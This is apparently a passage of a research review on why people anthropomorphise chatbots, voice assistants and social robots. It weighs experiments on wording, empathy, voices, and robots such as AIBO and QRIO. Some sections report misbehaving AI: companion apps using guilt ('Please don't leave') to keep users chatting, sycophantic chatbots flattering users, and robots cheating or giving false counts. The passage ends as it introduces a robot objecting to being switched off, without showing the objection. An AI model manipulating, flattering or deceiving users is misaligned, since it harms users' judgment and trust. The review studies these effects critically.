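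Neither experiment shows that adults use contingency as infants do. The researchers told the adults that another person might be present and asked them to find that person, whereas nobody asked the infants to find anything. Adults can also reason about why a partner failed to respond. They can certainly test a partner, though. Sundar and colleagues recall that when Apple introduced Siri, people commonly asked it difficult questions to see how it would respond, which they wouldn't have done with a human assistant. Some of the infants in Movellan and Watson's experiment had tested the faceless robot in much the same way, and they seem to have liked it better because it responded. But the adults already took Siri for a machine, and many were presumably hoping to find questions it couldn't answer.

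## Wording and voice

People who tested Siri with hard questions were often hoping for a funny reply, because Apple had written jokes for it. A joke takes no longer to deliver than a plain answer, so the wording of a reply can change a great deal while its speed and relevance stay the same.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has failed his driving test and asks when he can take it again. Any of these cues could go into the reply or stay out of it:

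| Cue | With the cue | Plain rewrite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I" and a name | "Alex here! I found that you can retake it after ten working days." | "A retake is possible after ten working days." |
| Claimed feelings, wishes or past | "It makes me sad that you failed." | "A fail means waiting ten working days." |
| Empathy and validation | "That sounds so disappointing. It's normal to feel low." | "About half of all tests end in a fail." |
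| Small talk and informal style | "Ugh, driving tests! Ten working days and you're good to go." | "The waiting period is ten working days." |
| Flattery | "You're obviously a gifted driver." | "Most of your faults were minor." |
| Self-disclosure | "I get things wrong all the time too. What happened?" | "What happened in the test?" |

Researchers can easily remove "I" from a chatbot's replies without losing information. Sympathy is harder to remove because it may include something the user didn't know, such as that feeling low is normal. Experiments that compare a warm chatbot with a plain one therefore often compare chatbots that gave people different information.

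### "I" and a name

The best-controlled test of "I" changed very little besides that word. In *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 1,485 American adults, who each clicked on 20 ready-made questions about cooking, travel, careers, illness and medication. Every answer began "Here's what I found" for some participants and "Here's what the system found" for the rest.

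The pronoun "I" had no detectable effect on anthropomorphism, which the researchers measured with five ratings, such as machine-like to human-like. An experiment of this size can reliably detect a *d* of about 0.15, so any effect was probably tiny. The data came from a larger experiment with 2,165 people. *Believing Anthropomorphism*, the original report on that experiment, says "I" made people rate the information as more accurate and less risky, but on only one of five topics, which could easily be chance.

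This manipulation was weak, though, because the answers were scripted and "I" appeared only in the opening phrase. Present-day chatbots use "I" with verbs such as "think", "remember" and "recommend". They even use it when denying that they are people, as in a ChatGPT reply that Karami and colleagues collected: "I don't have a personal name like a human". Removing the pronoun from a whole conversation might have more effect than removing it from a stock phrase.

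There is less evidence on names. Tsai and Chuan, in *How Effective Are Anthropomorphic Chatbots?*, tested a brand's chatbot in Taiwan and found that conversational wording had a clear advantage. Human names and faces did not always help, and the researchers advise companies not to use them by default.

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, gave a chatbot a name along with other humanlike cues. In their experiment, 2,400 participants in six countries chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. One version was called Alex, or a local equivalent, had a picture of a person, used slang and emojis, and varied the speed and length of its replies. Participants rated it 0.20 points more humanlike than the plain version on a five-point scale. Because the cues were combined, it is unclear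 whether the name contributed to the difference.

### Claims to feelings and wishes

When a chatbot says "It makes me sad that you failed," it makes a claim about itself that the user cannot check. Claims like this seem to affect what people believe about a chatbot more than the word "I" does.

In *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*, Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025) asked 123 South Koreans to rate how conscious Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus seemed in each of 99 passages. The researchers had scored every passage on eight features, and they analysed each participant's ratings separately. The model seemed more conscious to 39 participants when it reflected on itself, and to 35 when it expressed emotion. It seemed less conscious to 39 participants when it displayed knowledge.

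The researchers chose passages from existing conversations and did not edit them, so a passage about sadness may also have been more intimate or better written than one about tax. A stronger test would show people the same passage with and without the claimed feeling. Participants who knew more about language models also thought the model was more likely to be conscious, as did those who used chatbots more often. This fits poorly with the theory of Epley and colleagues, which predicts that people rely less on their knowledge of humans once they have other relevant knowledge.

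Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' results suggest that a friendly manner does not by itself lead people to see a chatbot as conscious. They instructed their chatbot not to claim emotions or a body. Its most humanlike version scored higher than the plain one on seven of ten ratings, but not on "conscious". In their earlier study of 1,100 people in ten countries, though, 75% rated a chatbot with similar restrictions as conscious. When the same people explained in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Some may have taken "conscious" to mean only that the chatbot was aware of what they had said.

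When a chatbot claims to want something, that can also change what people do. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what companion apps say when a user tries to leave. Users said goodbye in 11.5% of conversations on the wellness app Flourish and 23.2% on the older chatbot Cleverbot. The researchers then had a language model play the user and say goodbye to popular companion apps 1,200 times. In 37% of cases, the reply used an emotional tactic to prolong the conversation. Examples include "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave" and an offer to show the user a selfie.

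In experiments with 3,300 American adults, chatbot replies that tried to keep people from leaving increased their activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The increase is so large partly because people have little reason to continue after an ordinary goodbye. They stayed out of anger and curiosity, not enjoyment. Someone who stays to tell a chatbot that it has no right to keep her is treating it as a social partner, but she may not like it. People also found these replies manipulative and were more inclined to stop using the app, particularly when the wording was needy or coercive. A company would miss these reactions if it measured only conversation length.

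### Warmth, competence and empathy

People judge each other largely by warmth (friendliness and good intentions) and competence. Chatbots that seem more human often have more of both, so it is hard to tell which matters. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues varied the two separately in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (2026).

They instructed Google's Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth, and minimal, medium or maximal competence. This gave nine combinations, and each of 58 people tried all nine. Participants typed questions on a topic such as biology or relationships, and rated the chatbot on seven-point scales after every two exchanges. The table shows how much the ratings rose compared with the minimal level:

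| Change in the chatbot | Human-likeness | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medium warmth | +1.02 | +0.54 |
| Maximal warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Medium competence | no significant effect | +1.97 |
| Maximal competence | no significant effect | +2.31 |

Warmth made the chatbot seem more human, while competence mainly made people trust it. A competent answer may no longer distinguish a person from a machine, since people expect computers to know things. People also rated the chatbot as more human when they discussed relationships or a healthy lifestyle with it than when they discussed biology or history (4.09 versus 3.32).

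Most of the benefit of warmth came from increasing it from minimal to medium. Going from medium to maximal made no significant difference to either rating. Commercial chatbots are already fairly friendly, so their developers probably have little to gain from making them friendlier. Participants tried every version in one sitting, which would have made a cold reply stand out after a warm one. This may help explain why Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found a much smaller effect when each person met only one version. Their warm and sociable chatbot, which also asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, scored 0.18 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale.

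For the other 57 people in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, the chatbots varied in two kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy means working out what someone is thinking or feeling ("You'd practised for months, so this must seem unfair"). Affective empathy means sharing the feeling ("My heart sank when I read that"). Maximum affective empathy raised human-likeness by 0.49 points and maximum cognitive empathy raised it by 0.37, but only cognitive empathy increased trust.

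The two kinds of empathy, showing understanding and claiming to share people's feelings (affective empathy), were not cleanly separated, so we can't safely conclude that chatbots should do only the first. Instructions to show affective empathy made people think the chatbot understood them better, and had a slightly larger effect than the instructions meant to do this. Increasing either kind beyond the medium level did not help further. Karami and colleagues list "I completely understand" among ChatGPT's phrases. It would suit almost any sad message, so repeating it gives no further sign that the chatbot has followed the one it is answering.

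Empathy also seems to lose value when people know it comes from a machine. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert et al. (2026) found that an AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when the researchers labelled it as human. They also cite evidence that people find AI-written messages more empathic than human-written ones, particularly when they don't know an AI wrote them. The wording is evidently good enough, but many readers also seem to want a person to have meant it.

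### Ratings and behaviour

All of Kadambi and colleagues' results are ratings. The experiments that also recorded behaviour found less consistent effects.

In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) gave 312 Americans a map and a chatbot called NAVI, which directed them from a railway station to an embassy. One version was friendly and the other was direct, but both followed the same route. When NAVI was friendly, people were more satisfied with the conversation (*d* of about 0.36) and more likely to find the embassy (76% against 62%). However, they did not send more messages, and there was little sign that they copied its style.

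People did better on the map task with the friendly version, but its tone may not be the reason. The friendly version also repeated its directions when someone seemed confused and sometimes added tips about landmarks, while the direct version was not supposed to do either. Repetition could explain the better results without any social response. The abstract reports that only women were more successful with the friendly version, but the test for a difference between the sexes was not significant (*p* = 0.14). The gap between the two versions was significant among women and not among men, but this is weaker evidence of a sex difference than it seems, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when the two groups differ little.

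Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had people play a trust game with real rewards, in which they decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. The most humanlike version combined the name and slang with the warmth and follow-up questions. People wrote more to it than to the plain version (*d* = 0.25), but they entrusted it with the same number of points (*d* = 0.002). The experiment was large enough to rule out even a small effect on trust. The humanlike chatbot also wrote longer messages, and people may have matched its length, so the extra writing may not show greater attachment either.

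Their participants' explanations also give reason not to rely too heavily on what people say about cues. When participants in the earlier study explained why the chatbot seemed human or not, 32.1% mentioned the flow of the conversation and 24.4% whether the chatbot understood their point of view. Only 5.5% mentioned empathy, and hardly anyone mentioned warmth. Yet warmth clearly raises ratings of human-likeness when experimenters vary it. People may not know what affected them, or they may notice warmth only when it is missing.

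### Small talk and informal style

Companies wanted customer-service chatbots to sound less stiff even before language models became common. Researchers call this more relaxed style "conversational human voice", although the term usually refers to written text. The style includes greeting customers by name, using informal language and inviting them to respond.

In 2019 Christine Liebrecht and Charlotte van der Weegen tested this style in an experiment with 125 people, reported in *Menselijke chatbots*. The style increased social presence, and people who felt more of it had a better opinion of the brand. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, a near-replication from April 2026, found the same pattern with generally smaller effects. The style had no significant overall effect on how warm people thought the chatbot was.

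The near-replication still supports the original result, unlike the failed replication of Nass's politeness experiment. The effects might have shrunk because people now expect a chatbot to write like a friendly employee, which was unusual in 2019. The original might also have overestimated the effect, because it had only about 62 people for each style, enough to reliably detect only a *d* of 0.5 or more. Comparing people who rarely use chatbots with people who use them daily could help separate these explanations.

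An informal style can also put people off. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' experiment, Japanese participants who saw the version with the name, slang and emojis but without the warmer manner were less willing to use it again, trusted it less and were less likely to see it as a friend. Brazilians tended to respond well to the humanlike versions. Each version had only about 100 participants per country and the researchers call this analysis exploratory, so it would be premature to design a separate chatbot for Japan. Single words can also have different effects across cultures. *Humanizing Machines* (2025), a review of humanlike design in language models, notes that "maybe" sounds polite to Americans but evasive to Koreans.

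People within one country differ too. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues ran three experiments with 100 people each. They instructed a language model to write as if it were anxious or calm, extroverted or introverted, or similar to the participant or their exact opposite. People felt more affiliation with a model that seemed to share their traits, even though they knew it was artificial. A chatty style might therefore appeal to talkative people and tire everyone else, and an average across both groups would hide this.

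The effect of a chatbot's style also depends on whether the chatbot does its job. *Humanizing Machines* cites studies in which humanlike wording raised people's expectations, so a single failure left them angrier and less satisfied. If the man asks three times when he can retake his test and gets only cheerful replies with no date, he would probably prefer an error message.

### Flattery

In the 1990s, Fogg and Nass found that flattery from a computer improved people's mood even though they knew it was groundless. Language models can flatter more subtly, by complimenting a particular sentence in someone's essay or just by agreeing with them.

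Researchers call the habit of telling users what they want to hear "sycophancy". Myra Cheng and colleagues tested its effects in two 2025 experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. People who got sycophantic answers were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the model more and were keener to use it again. Like Fogg and Nass's results, these findings don't show that people treated the machine as a social partner.

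Flattery seems to backfire when it is obvious. In another experiment from 2025, with 224 people, Yuan Sun and Ting Wang varied whether a chatbot was friendly and whether it shifted its opinions towards the user's. Shifting towards the user's opinion made an unfriendly chatbot seem more genuine and increased people's trust in it, but had the opposite effects for a friendly one. A friendly chatbot might have agreed with anything, so its agreement is weaker evidence that the user's argument was good than agreement from an unfriendly one.

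Kadambi and colleagues similarly say that very friendly but incompetent chatbots seemed less human and more frustrating. Their results don't support the first claim, because warmth raised perceived human-likeness by a similar amount at every level of competence, as far as their test could detect (*p* = 0.15 for the interaction).

### Disclosure that invites disclosure

When one person reveals something personal, the other usually reveals something in return. In 2000, Youngme Moon tested whether a computer could start such an exchange. Her computer asked people intimate questions, such as what they felt most guilty about. For some participants, it first revealed something about itself, such as that it sometimes crashed at inconvenient moments, and these participants gave more intimate answers.

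Moon's computer could truthfully disclose a fault, because computers do crash, but a chatbot that says it failed its own driving test is describing something that never happened. Designers can avoid this by having the chatbot disclose real limitations ("I sometimes give wrong dates, so please check this one"), but such remarks may not sound very intimate now that chatbots commonly carry similar warnings.

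Yi-Chieh Lee and colleagues tested the same idea with a chatbot in 2020. For three weeks, 47 people each chatted with one of three versions, which disclosed a lot about itself, a little, or nothing. Throughout the study, people told more about themselves to the version that disclosed the most. The groups were small, but the study measured what people actually wrote, and three weeks is long enough for some of the novelty to wear off. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) summarises later work with similar results, and adds that the benefits depend on whether the disclosure is relevant and appropriate. Most experiments used generic disclosures unrelated to what was worrying the user.

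When a chatbot discloses something personal, people may feel that they owe it a disclosure in return. But the chatbot's disclosure also gives them an example of how long and how personal an answer should be. An experimenter could separate these explanations by having the chatbot quote a stranger ("One person told us that she still feels guilty about leaving her brother") before it asks its question. If people open up as much as they do when the chatbot talks about itself, they are following an example and not returning a favour.

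Whether people believe their partner is human also matters. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, reports an experiment in which people revealed more to a chatbot, and found it more supportive, when they thought it was a person. The dating-profile study by Szczuka and colleagues found no such effect, perhaps because its participants had nobody to confide in.

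### What speech adds to the same words

A printed sentence leaves out much of what a speaker conveys. "You passed" becomes a question if the pitch rises at the end. Emphasis can change what a sentence implies, so "I *thought* you'd pass" and "I thought *you'd* pass" suggest different things about who failed. A hesitation before "fine" suggests that something isn't fine, and a laugh can turn an insult into a joke. Accent can tell listeners roughly where a speaker comes from, and Jones and Zellou found that it affected people's responses even when the speaker was an app.

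In 2016 Juliana Schroeder and Nicholas Epley tested whether these features make people think of a human mind. Participants guessed whether a person or a computer had written a script. They were more likely to guess a person when they heard a human voice read the script than when they read it themselves. Watching a silent, subtitled video of the speaker did not have this effect. The effect also disappeared when the voice lacked natural variation in pace and intonation, so people seem to have responded to the voice's expressiveness and not just its presence.

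Synthetic voices used to lack most of this variation, but listeners now perceive the better ones as close to human recordings. In Cohn and colleagues' experiment, half of the participants only read the answers, while the other half also heard one of these better voices, a female one, read them aloud. The voice raised the anthropomorphism score by about half a point on a scale that goes up to 25 (*d* ≈ 0.13). Age made more difference. People aged 18 to 26 scored about 1.1 points below the average for all age groups, with or without the voice.

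People who heard the voice also rated the answers as slightly more accurate, although the words were identical. They did not rate the system as more trustworthy overall. When participants explained whether it seemed like a real person, those who had heard the voice were more likely to mention robots or machines, to say either that it sounded like one or that it didn't. A voice can seem robotic in ways that text can't, so a poor one might well make a chatbot seem less human than text alone would.

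This experiment provides little evidence about voices that laugh, hesitate or sound concerned, because its voice read prepared answers in a clear, even style. Nobody could interrupt the voice or speak to it.

### A month of talking to ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a much longer trial with a voice that could hold a conversation. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Some typed, some spoke to a professional-sounding voice, and the rest spoke to an "engaging" one that was more expressive and responsive.

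| Version | Average minutes a day |
| --- | --- |
| Text | 4.35 |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 |

People can read an answer faster than a voice can speak it, so the extra minutes with the voices don't necessarily show greater interest. Comparing the two voices avoids this problem, and people talked with the engaging one for about 36 seconds longer each day. However, the researchers' instructions changed what it said as well as how it sounded. A trial would have to give both groups the same words to isolate the effect of the sound.

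The effects on people's feelings are harder to interpret. For the same amount of daily use, people with either voice were slightly less lonely and slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot at the end than people who typed. These advantages faded among heavy users, and heavy users of the neutral voice also socialised less with other people than those who typed.

Comparing people with the same daily use is risky when the voice affects how long they talk. Five and a half minutes a day was ordinary for someone with the neutral voice but more than usual for someone who typed. Someone who typed for that long may have been keener on the chatbot than most, and perhaps lonelier at the start in ways that the initial questionnaire missed. That alone could make the voices look better than they are.

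*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's companion paper, reports that nearly 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before. Novelty might have increased their use, but average use hardly changed over the four weeks. Steady use is weak evidence that the appeal lasted, because the participants had agreed to talk to ChatGPT every day whether or not they still enjoyed it.

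### Voices and security

KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* describes a study from October 2026 by Andrew Chen of the University of Kansas and colleagues. People who found their voice assistant more humanlike enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. Human-likeness had no direct link with perceived risk once the researchers accounted for enjoyment.

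The study surveyed 277 people who already used voice assistants, so it can't establish that the design caused people to disregard the risks, as the headline suggests. The influence could run the other way, since someone who isn't worried about security can relax, enjoy the assistant and think of it as more human. The survey also missed anyone who had already got rid of their device because it was listening. It measured how risky people thought the assistant was, not what they did about it. An experimenter could give people the same assistant with either a flat or an expressive voice and count how many in each group switch off the microphone before a private conversation.

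## Social robots and virtual pets

A voice assistant can sound concerned, but a robot has a body, so it can also look up when someone walks into the room. People can see where its eyes or cameras point, and whether it has turned towards them or someone else. They can also touch it. It moves through the space they are using, so it may get in their way, follow them or fall over at their feet.

Some of these cues also work with on-screen characters. Viljoen and Day (2024), in *Social robot or digital avatar, users interact with this AI technology*, describe interviews with 15 people about robots and on-screen characters. One had smiled back at a robot without meaning to, and another had reached out to touch a character's hair on the screen.

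To measure the effect of a robot's physical presence, experimenters have to keep its looks and behaviour the same. In 2011 Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues did this with Nico, a humanoid robot at Yale University, which people met either in the room or over live video. When Nico asked them to put some books in a rubbish bin, people in the room with it were more likely to do so than people on video. Some of the people on video may just have been unsure what to do, because a gesture towards a bin is harder to follow on a screen.

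A humanlike body has little effect without humanlike behaviour. Live Science's *Human-like robot tricks people into thinking it has a mind* describes an experiment with the humanoid robot iCub. People who had seen iCub behave in a humanlike way were more likely afterwards to explain its actions by its intentions, while those who had seen it behave more mechanically kept to mechanical explanations. Similarly, most infants in Meltzoff and colleagues' experiment ignored a robot's turn if it had stood motionless beforehand, even though it had a head and arms.

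A virtual pet, which nobody expects to talk, gives different cues: it needs feeding and attention, it changes with how its owner treats it, and it can die.

### The Tamagotchi

The Japanese company Bandai launched the Tamagotchi in 1996. It was a plastic egg on a key chain, with simple animations on a low-resolution screen, and yet people became extremely attached to it, as Donath, in *Artificial Pets*, points out. An owner's day with it repeated the same four steps:

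1. **Need.** As time passes, the creature on the screen becomes hungry, dirty or bored.
2. **Alert.** The egg beeps.
3. **Care.** The owner presses the right button to feed the creature, clean up after it or play with it.
4. **Growth or death.** A creature that gets enough care grows up, and the quality of the care affects which adult it becomes. A neglected one dies, or runs away in some gentler versions.

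Donath (2018), in *The Robot Dog Fetches for Whom?*, calls these needs unpredictable but urgent, and says that people spent a lot of time on them, often when it was inconvenient. The owner responds to the toy's beeps, whereas in the infant experiments the object responded to the infant. Smoke alarms also demand a response, but people don't grow fond of them, so the demand can't be the whole explanation. The Tamagotchi also presents the demand as a creature's hunger, and the creature's growth reflects the care its owner has given it.

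The evidence for attachment is mostly anecdotal. In Design Week's *Friends you can count on*, the psychologist Mark Griffiths mentioned reports of children who went through a kind of bereavement when their Tamagotchi died, and suggested that people like to be needed. But the children may have been upset about losing weeks of work, as they would be if someone deleted their saved game.

An experiment could separate these explanations. One group would get an ordinary virtual pet. A second group would get a pet that beeps at the same moments but thrives whether or not they care for it. A third group would press the same buttons just as often to keep a coloured bar from shrinking. The experimenter could then announce that new batteries will erase everything, and count how many people in each group object. If the owners of the dependent pet objected most, that would indicate that the need for care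 has an effect beyond those of effort and cute animation.

Asking children whether a social robot or virtual pet is alive yields few clear answers. Turkle (2004) found that they shifted between saying that robots were alive because they had bodies, that robots would be alive if they had feelings, and that robots were alive the way insects are.

### A robot dog and a stuffed dog

Sony sold a robot dog called AIBO from 1999 to 2006. It had a puppy's rounded shape, flapping ears and a wagging tail, but it looked plainly mechanical. According to Donath, its designers wanted people to expect little of it and then be impressed by how it moved. They gave it internal "emotional states" that helped determine how it responded to events, so it might offer a paw to an outstretched hand, hesitate, or do something else. They also made it respond quickly to a loud noise but pause before responding to certain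 other events, as if it were thinking.

Bruce Blumberg, who created a virtual dog called Silas, told Utne Reader that the best creature surprises people just enough that they keep coming up with new explanations that make sense. He said a creature is dull if it always does the same thing and impossible to explain if it behaves randomly. His view is close to what Epley and colleagues call effectance motivation, and it fits the finding that ten-month-olds followed a figure only after a partly predictable exchange.

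In *Robotic Pets in the Lives of Preschool Children*, Kahn, Friedman and colleagues compared the robotic dog AIBO with a plush dog of about the same size. They tested 80 children, half aged about three to four and half about five to six. Each child answered questions while playing with each dog for part of a 45-minute session. The researchers also filmed what the children did.

| | AIBO | Stuffed dog |
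| --- | --- | --- |
| **Average share of children who said it** | | |
| was alive or could die | 25% | 20% |
| had biological properties, such as eating | 46% | 48% |
| had mental states, such as feeling happy | 66% | 64% |
| could be a friend or a comfort | 76% | 82% |
| had moral standing (for example, that hitting it was wrong) | 63% | 67% |
| **Number of times the children** | | |
| showed affection | 294 | 310 |
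| explored it | 221 | 150 |
| startled or backed away | 143 | 1 |
| handled it roughly | 39 | 184 |
| moved it or spoke for it | 20 | 207 |
| acted as if it would respond in kind | 683 | 180 |

The children gave similar answers about AIBO, a robot costing over a thousand dollars, and a stuffed dog, but this may not mean that the two made the same impression on them. A preschooler who says that a stuffed dog feels happy is probably pretending, and she may have been pretending about AIBO too. Small children also tend to say yes to adults' questions.

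The children played pretend with the stuffed dog, hopping it across the floor towards its toy and making its noises. They seldom did this with AIBO, the robot dog, and instead put a ball in front of it, told it to kick and waited. They were equally affectionate to both dogs, so AIBO's movement didn't make them fonder of it, but it did make them expect a response.

Kahn and colleagues think the children behaved with the robot dog AIBO much as they would with a live dog, and they take the flinching as evidence that the children believed AIBO could be a threat. That conclusion is too strong, because a child will also flinch from a toy car that suddenly starts moving. Some of the other differences between how children treated AIBO and the stuffed animals also have ordinary explanations. Children have no need to make AIBO walk, since it walks on its own. University of Washington's *Can mechanical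 pets teach kids life lessons* (2002) describes children stroking AIBO behind the ears but sitting on the stuffed animals. This may be because AIBO was hard, heavy and unfamiliar.

The comparison between AIBO and the plush dog doesn't isolate any one cue, because the two differed in movement, sound, material and novelty as well as in responsiveness. A yoked AIBO that repeated its movements from the previous child's session would show how much of the children's waiting and offering depended on its responses.

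*Robotic Pets in Human Lives* (Melson, Kahn and colleagues, 2009) draws on observations of 72 older children who met both AIBO and a real dog. Nearly half petted the robot gently at least once, according to a summary by the British Psychological Society, and the children were no more likely to say it was all right to hit the robot than to hit the dog. The older they were, the less real they tended to find the robot. Their disapproval of hitting is weak evidence that they thought AIBO could be hurt, because most children also know not to hit somebody else's laptop.

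### What AIBO's owners wrote

In *Hardware companions?*, Friedman, Kahn and Hagman (2003) analysed 6,438 messages from online AIBO forums, which Melson and colleagues attribute to 182 adult owners. The owners discussed AIBO as a piece of technology (75%), as lifelike in some way (49%), as having mental states (60%) and as a social companion (59%). They seldom gave it moral standing, such as a right to respect or responsibility for its actions.

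The first and third figures add up to 135%, so at least 35% must have treated AIBO both as a machine and as something with a mind. Some of this was surely figurative. An owner who writes that his AIBO is sulking may mean it no more literally than a sailor who says her boat dislikes a following wind. Owners' behavior is better evidence of what they believed. Donath notes that many chose a robot over a real dog partly for convenience, and liked being able to turn it off when they went on holiday, which they would probably have hesitated to do if they thought AIBO would mind.

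These owners had paid a lot for a robot and joined a forum to talk about it, so we can't tell from them how a typical person would respond.

Some AIBO owners remained devoted for years. After Sony stopped supplying repairs in 2014, private businesses took over, and one repairer, a former Sony engineer, said that owners regarded AIBO as family. In 2015 a temple in Chiba, Japan, held a funeral for 19 AIBOs that no longer worked, and the head priest prayed for their souls. Donath explains that Japan has an old custom of farewell rites for useful objects, including broken sewing needles and spectacles, which nobody supposes had feelings. The funeral was a social response, but owners could take part in it without believing that AIBO had an inner life.

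### Five months with QRIO

In *Socialization between toddlers and robots at an early childhood education center*, Tanaka, Cicourel and Movellan (2007) put QRIO, a 23-inch humanoid robot developed by Sony, in a San Diego nursery classroom for 45 sessions over five months. About a dozen toddlers could come and go between QRIO's room, another playroom and the playground. An operator sent the robot a short instruction, such as a direction to walk in or a cue to dance, every 141 seconds on average, and QRIO's own software controlled the rest of its behaviour.

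Five students who didn't know the purpose of the study watched 15 of the sessions on video and turned a dial to show how good the interaction looked from moment to moment. Their ratings rose over the first 27 sessions.

In the first ten sessions, the robot QRIO's movements were impressive but didn't seem to depend on what the children did. The operator tried to make it wave at individual children, but by the time its arm went up, the child had gone. From session 11, QRIO giggled whenever someone touched its head. Tanaka and colleagues credit this simple rule with a breakthrough because it made QRIO's responsiveness obvious to the children. The giggling continued to start interactions for the rest of the study.

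Making QRIO giggle when touched isolates the effect of responding to touch fairly well in principle, since the robot's body and other abilities stayed the same. But no second classroom had a robot that giggled just as often at random, so the toddlers might have liked the giggling whatever triggered it. They were also getting older and more used to QRIO. Touches to its head, face, trunk and legs peaked around session 16 and then declined, so part of the attraction may have been novelty.

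The next phase provides stronger evidence. For 15 sessions the researchers made QRIO highly predictable. In six of these it danced to the same song 20 times in half an hour, with ten seconds of silence before each repeat. The ratings fell within each session and from one session to the next. The ratings returned to their earlier level when QRIO got its full range of behaviour back for the last three sessions, so growing up can't explain the pattern.

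However, the robot also did far fewer things, so predictability wasn't the only change. Toddlers would tire of hearing the same song over and over, whoever was dancing to it. In half of the six dance sessions, QRIO performed a fixed routine, and in the other half it moved according to the motion its cameras picked up. The ratings showed no significant difference, even though QRIO was more responsive in the second kind of session. The children may not have noticed the connection, because a dance that varies with all the movement in the room is less obviously a response than a giggle that follows a pat on the head.

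The researchers also left two toys in the room, a teddy bear and a lifeless robot, nicknamed Robby, that looked like QRIO. The children ignored the teddy. They were often rough with Robby but never with QRIO. When QRIO lay down at the end of a session because its battery was low, they put a blanket on it and said "night-night". Early on, some cried when QRIO fell over. After a month they seldom cried and instead helped it up, sometimes after a teacher had told them not to.

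Children cared for QRIO, though it wasn't designed as a pet, because it lay down and fell over, which a chatbot can't do. They were gentle partly because their teachers had taught them to be careful with it. The researchers had told the teachers that QRIO could fall without harm, but the teachers didn't want the children to learn to push each other over.

Tanaka and colleagues conclude that the children came to treat QRIO as a peer rather than a toy. Their main evidence is where the children touched it. At first the pattern was unrelated to how toddlers touch each other, but by the end the two matched almost perfectly, with most touches on the hands and arms. This is a clever measure because an 18-month-old is not going to choose where to touch a robot to please the experimenter. However, the published percentages for deliberate touches between children correspond to just 17 touches, nine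 of them on the hands or arms. The same pattern would also appear if the children had learned to pull the robot up by the hand when it fell.

### A robot that cheats

Adults can get into an argument with a robot without touching it. In 2010 Elaine Short, Justin Hart and two colleagues had people play 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors with a robot named Nico. For some players, the robot declared itself the winner in three rounds that it had lost or tied. For others, it also changed its hand to the winning gesture. For a third group, it played fairly.

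Hart summarises the results for students in *CS 309 Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*. The honest robot bored people, and they took the false announcements for a malfunction. When Nico changed its hand, they thought it was cheating, became more engaged and attributed more agency to it, seeing it as acting on purpose.

Comparing the two cheating robots is useful because both cheated people out of the same rounds, but the second did so with a movement that made sense only as a way to win. However, the second robot also moved more and behaved more oddly, and either could have drawn attention. Litoiu and colleagues addressed this in 2015 by having a robot change its gesture to win, to tie or to lose. Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues (2020), in *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, report that people were more likely to see the robot as an agent when it cheated to win. Extra movement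 can't explain this, because a robot that changes its gesture to lose moves just as much.

Perhaps people simply see agency in anything that behaves badly. Yasuda and colleagues tested this with 80 people, 20 in each of four groups, who played 30 rounds against a small humanoid called Nao. In two rounds that the robot had lost, it cheated, swore, told the player "you still suck at this game", or said that it needed to stretch its hand. The researchers then worked out what share of everything a player said to the robot fell in those two rounds:

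| What the robot did | Share of the player's words |
| --- | --- |
| Cheated | 35.5% |
| Insulted the player | 15.1% |
| Swore | 10.1% |
| Stretched its hand | 6.5% |

Two rounds are 6.7% of 30, so the stretching had no effect on how much people talked. Cheating had a clear effect, larger than that of stretching or swearing, though its advantage over insults narrowly missed significance. Players mostly found the swearing and insults funny, whereas cheating produced more anger, confusion and surprise.

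Yasuda and colleagues see this as support for the idea that people are especially alert to cheats. A simpler explanation is that cheating gave players something to dispute. Unlike an insult, it changed the score, so players who wanted the round back had to speak up.

The players' written descriptions afterwards have a similar problem, because it is hard to report cheating without implying a purpose. Players who had seen the robot cheat used the language of agents and intentions more than those who had seen it stretch, but not significantly more than those it had sworn at or insulted. One answer that counted as attributing an intention was "The robot rigged the game in his own favor". Asking players something unrelated to the game, such as whether the robot would recognise them next week, would be a better test of what they thought it was.

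People will also hold a robot responsible when it costs them money. Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie gave 40 students a false count of the items they had found in a scavenger hunt and denied them a $20 prize. Most of them argued with it, and about 65% said it was at least somewhat morally accountable. They held it less accountable than a person but more accountable than a vending machine.

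### A robot that asks to stay on

People switch off machines but not other people, so Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, used switching off a robot to test how people respond when it asks for something on its own behalf. Their 85 participants, nearly all German students, spent about ten minutes with the robot Nao, planning a week and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. For half of them, Nao was chatty, joked and talked about itself, and for the rest it kept to the task. An experimenter controlled it from another room.

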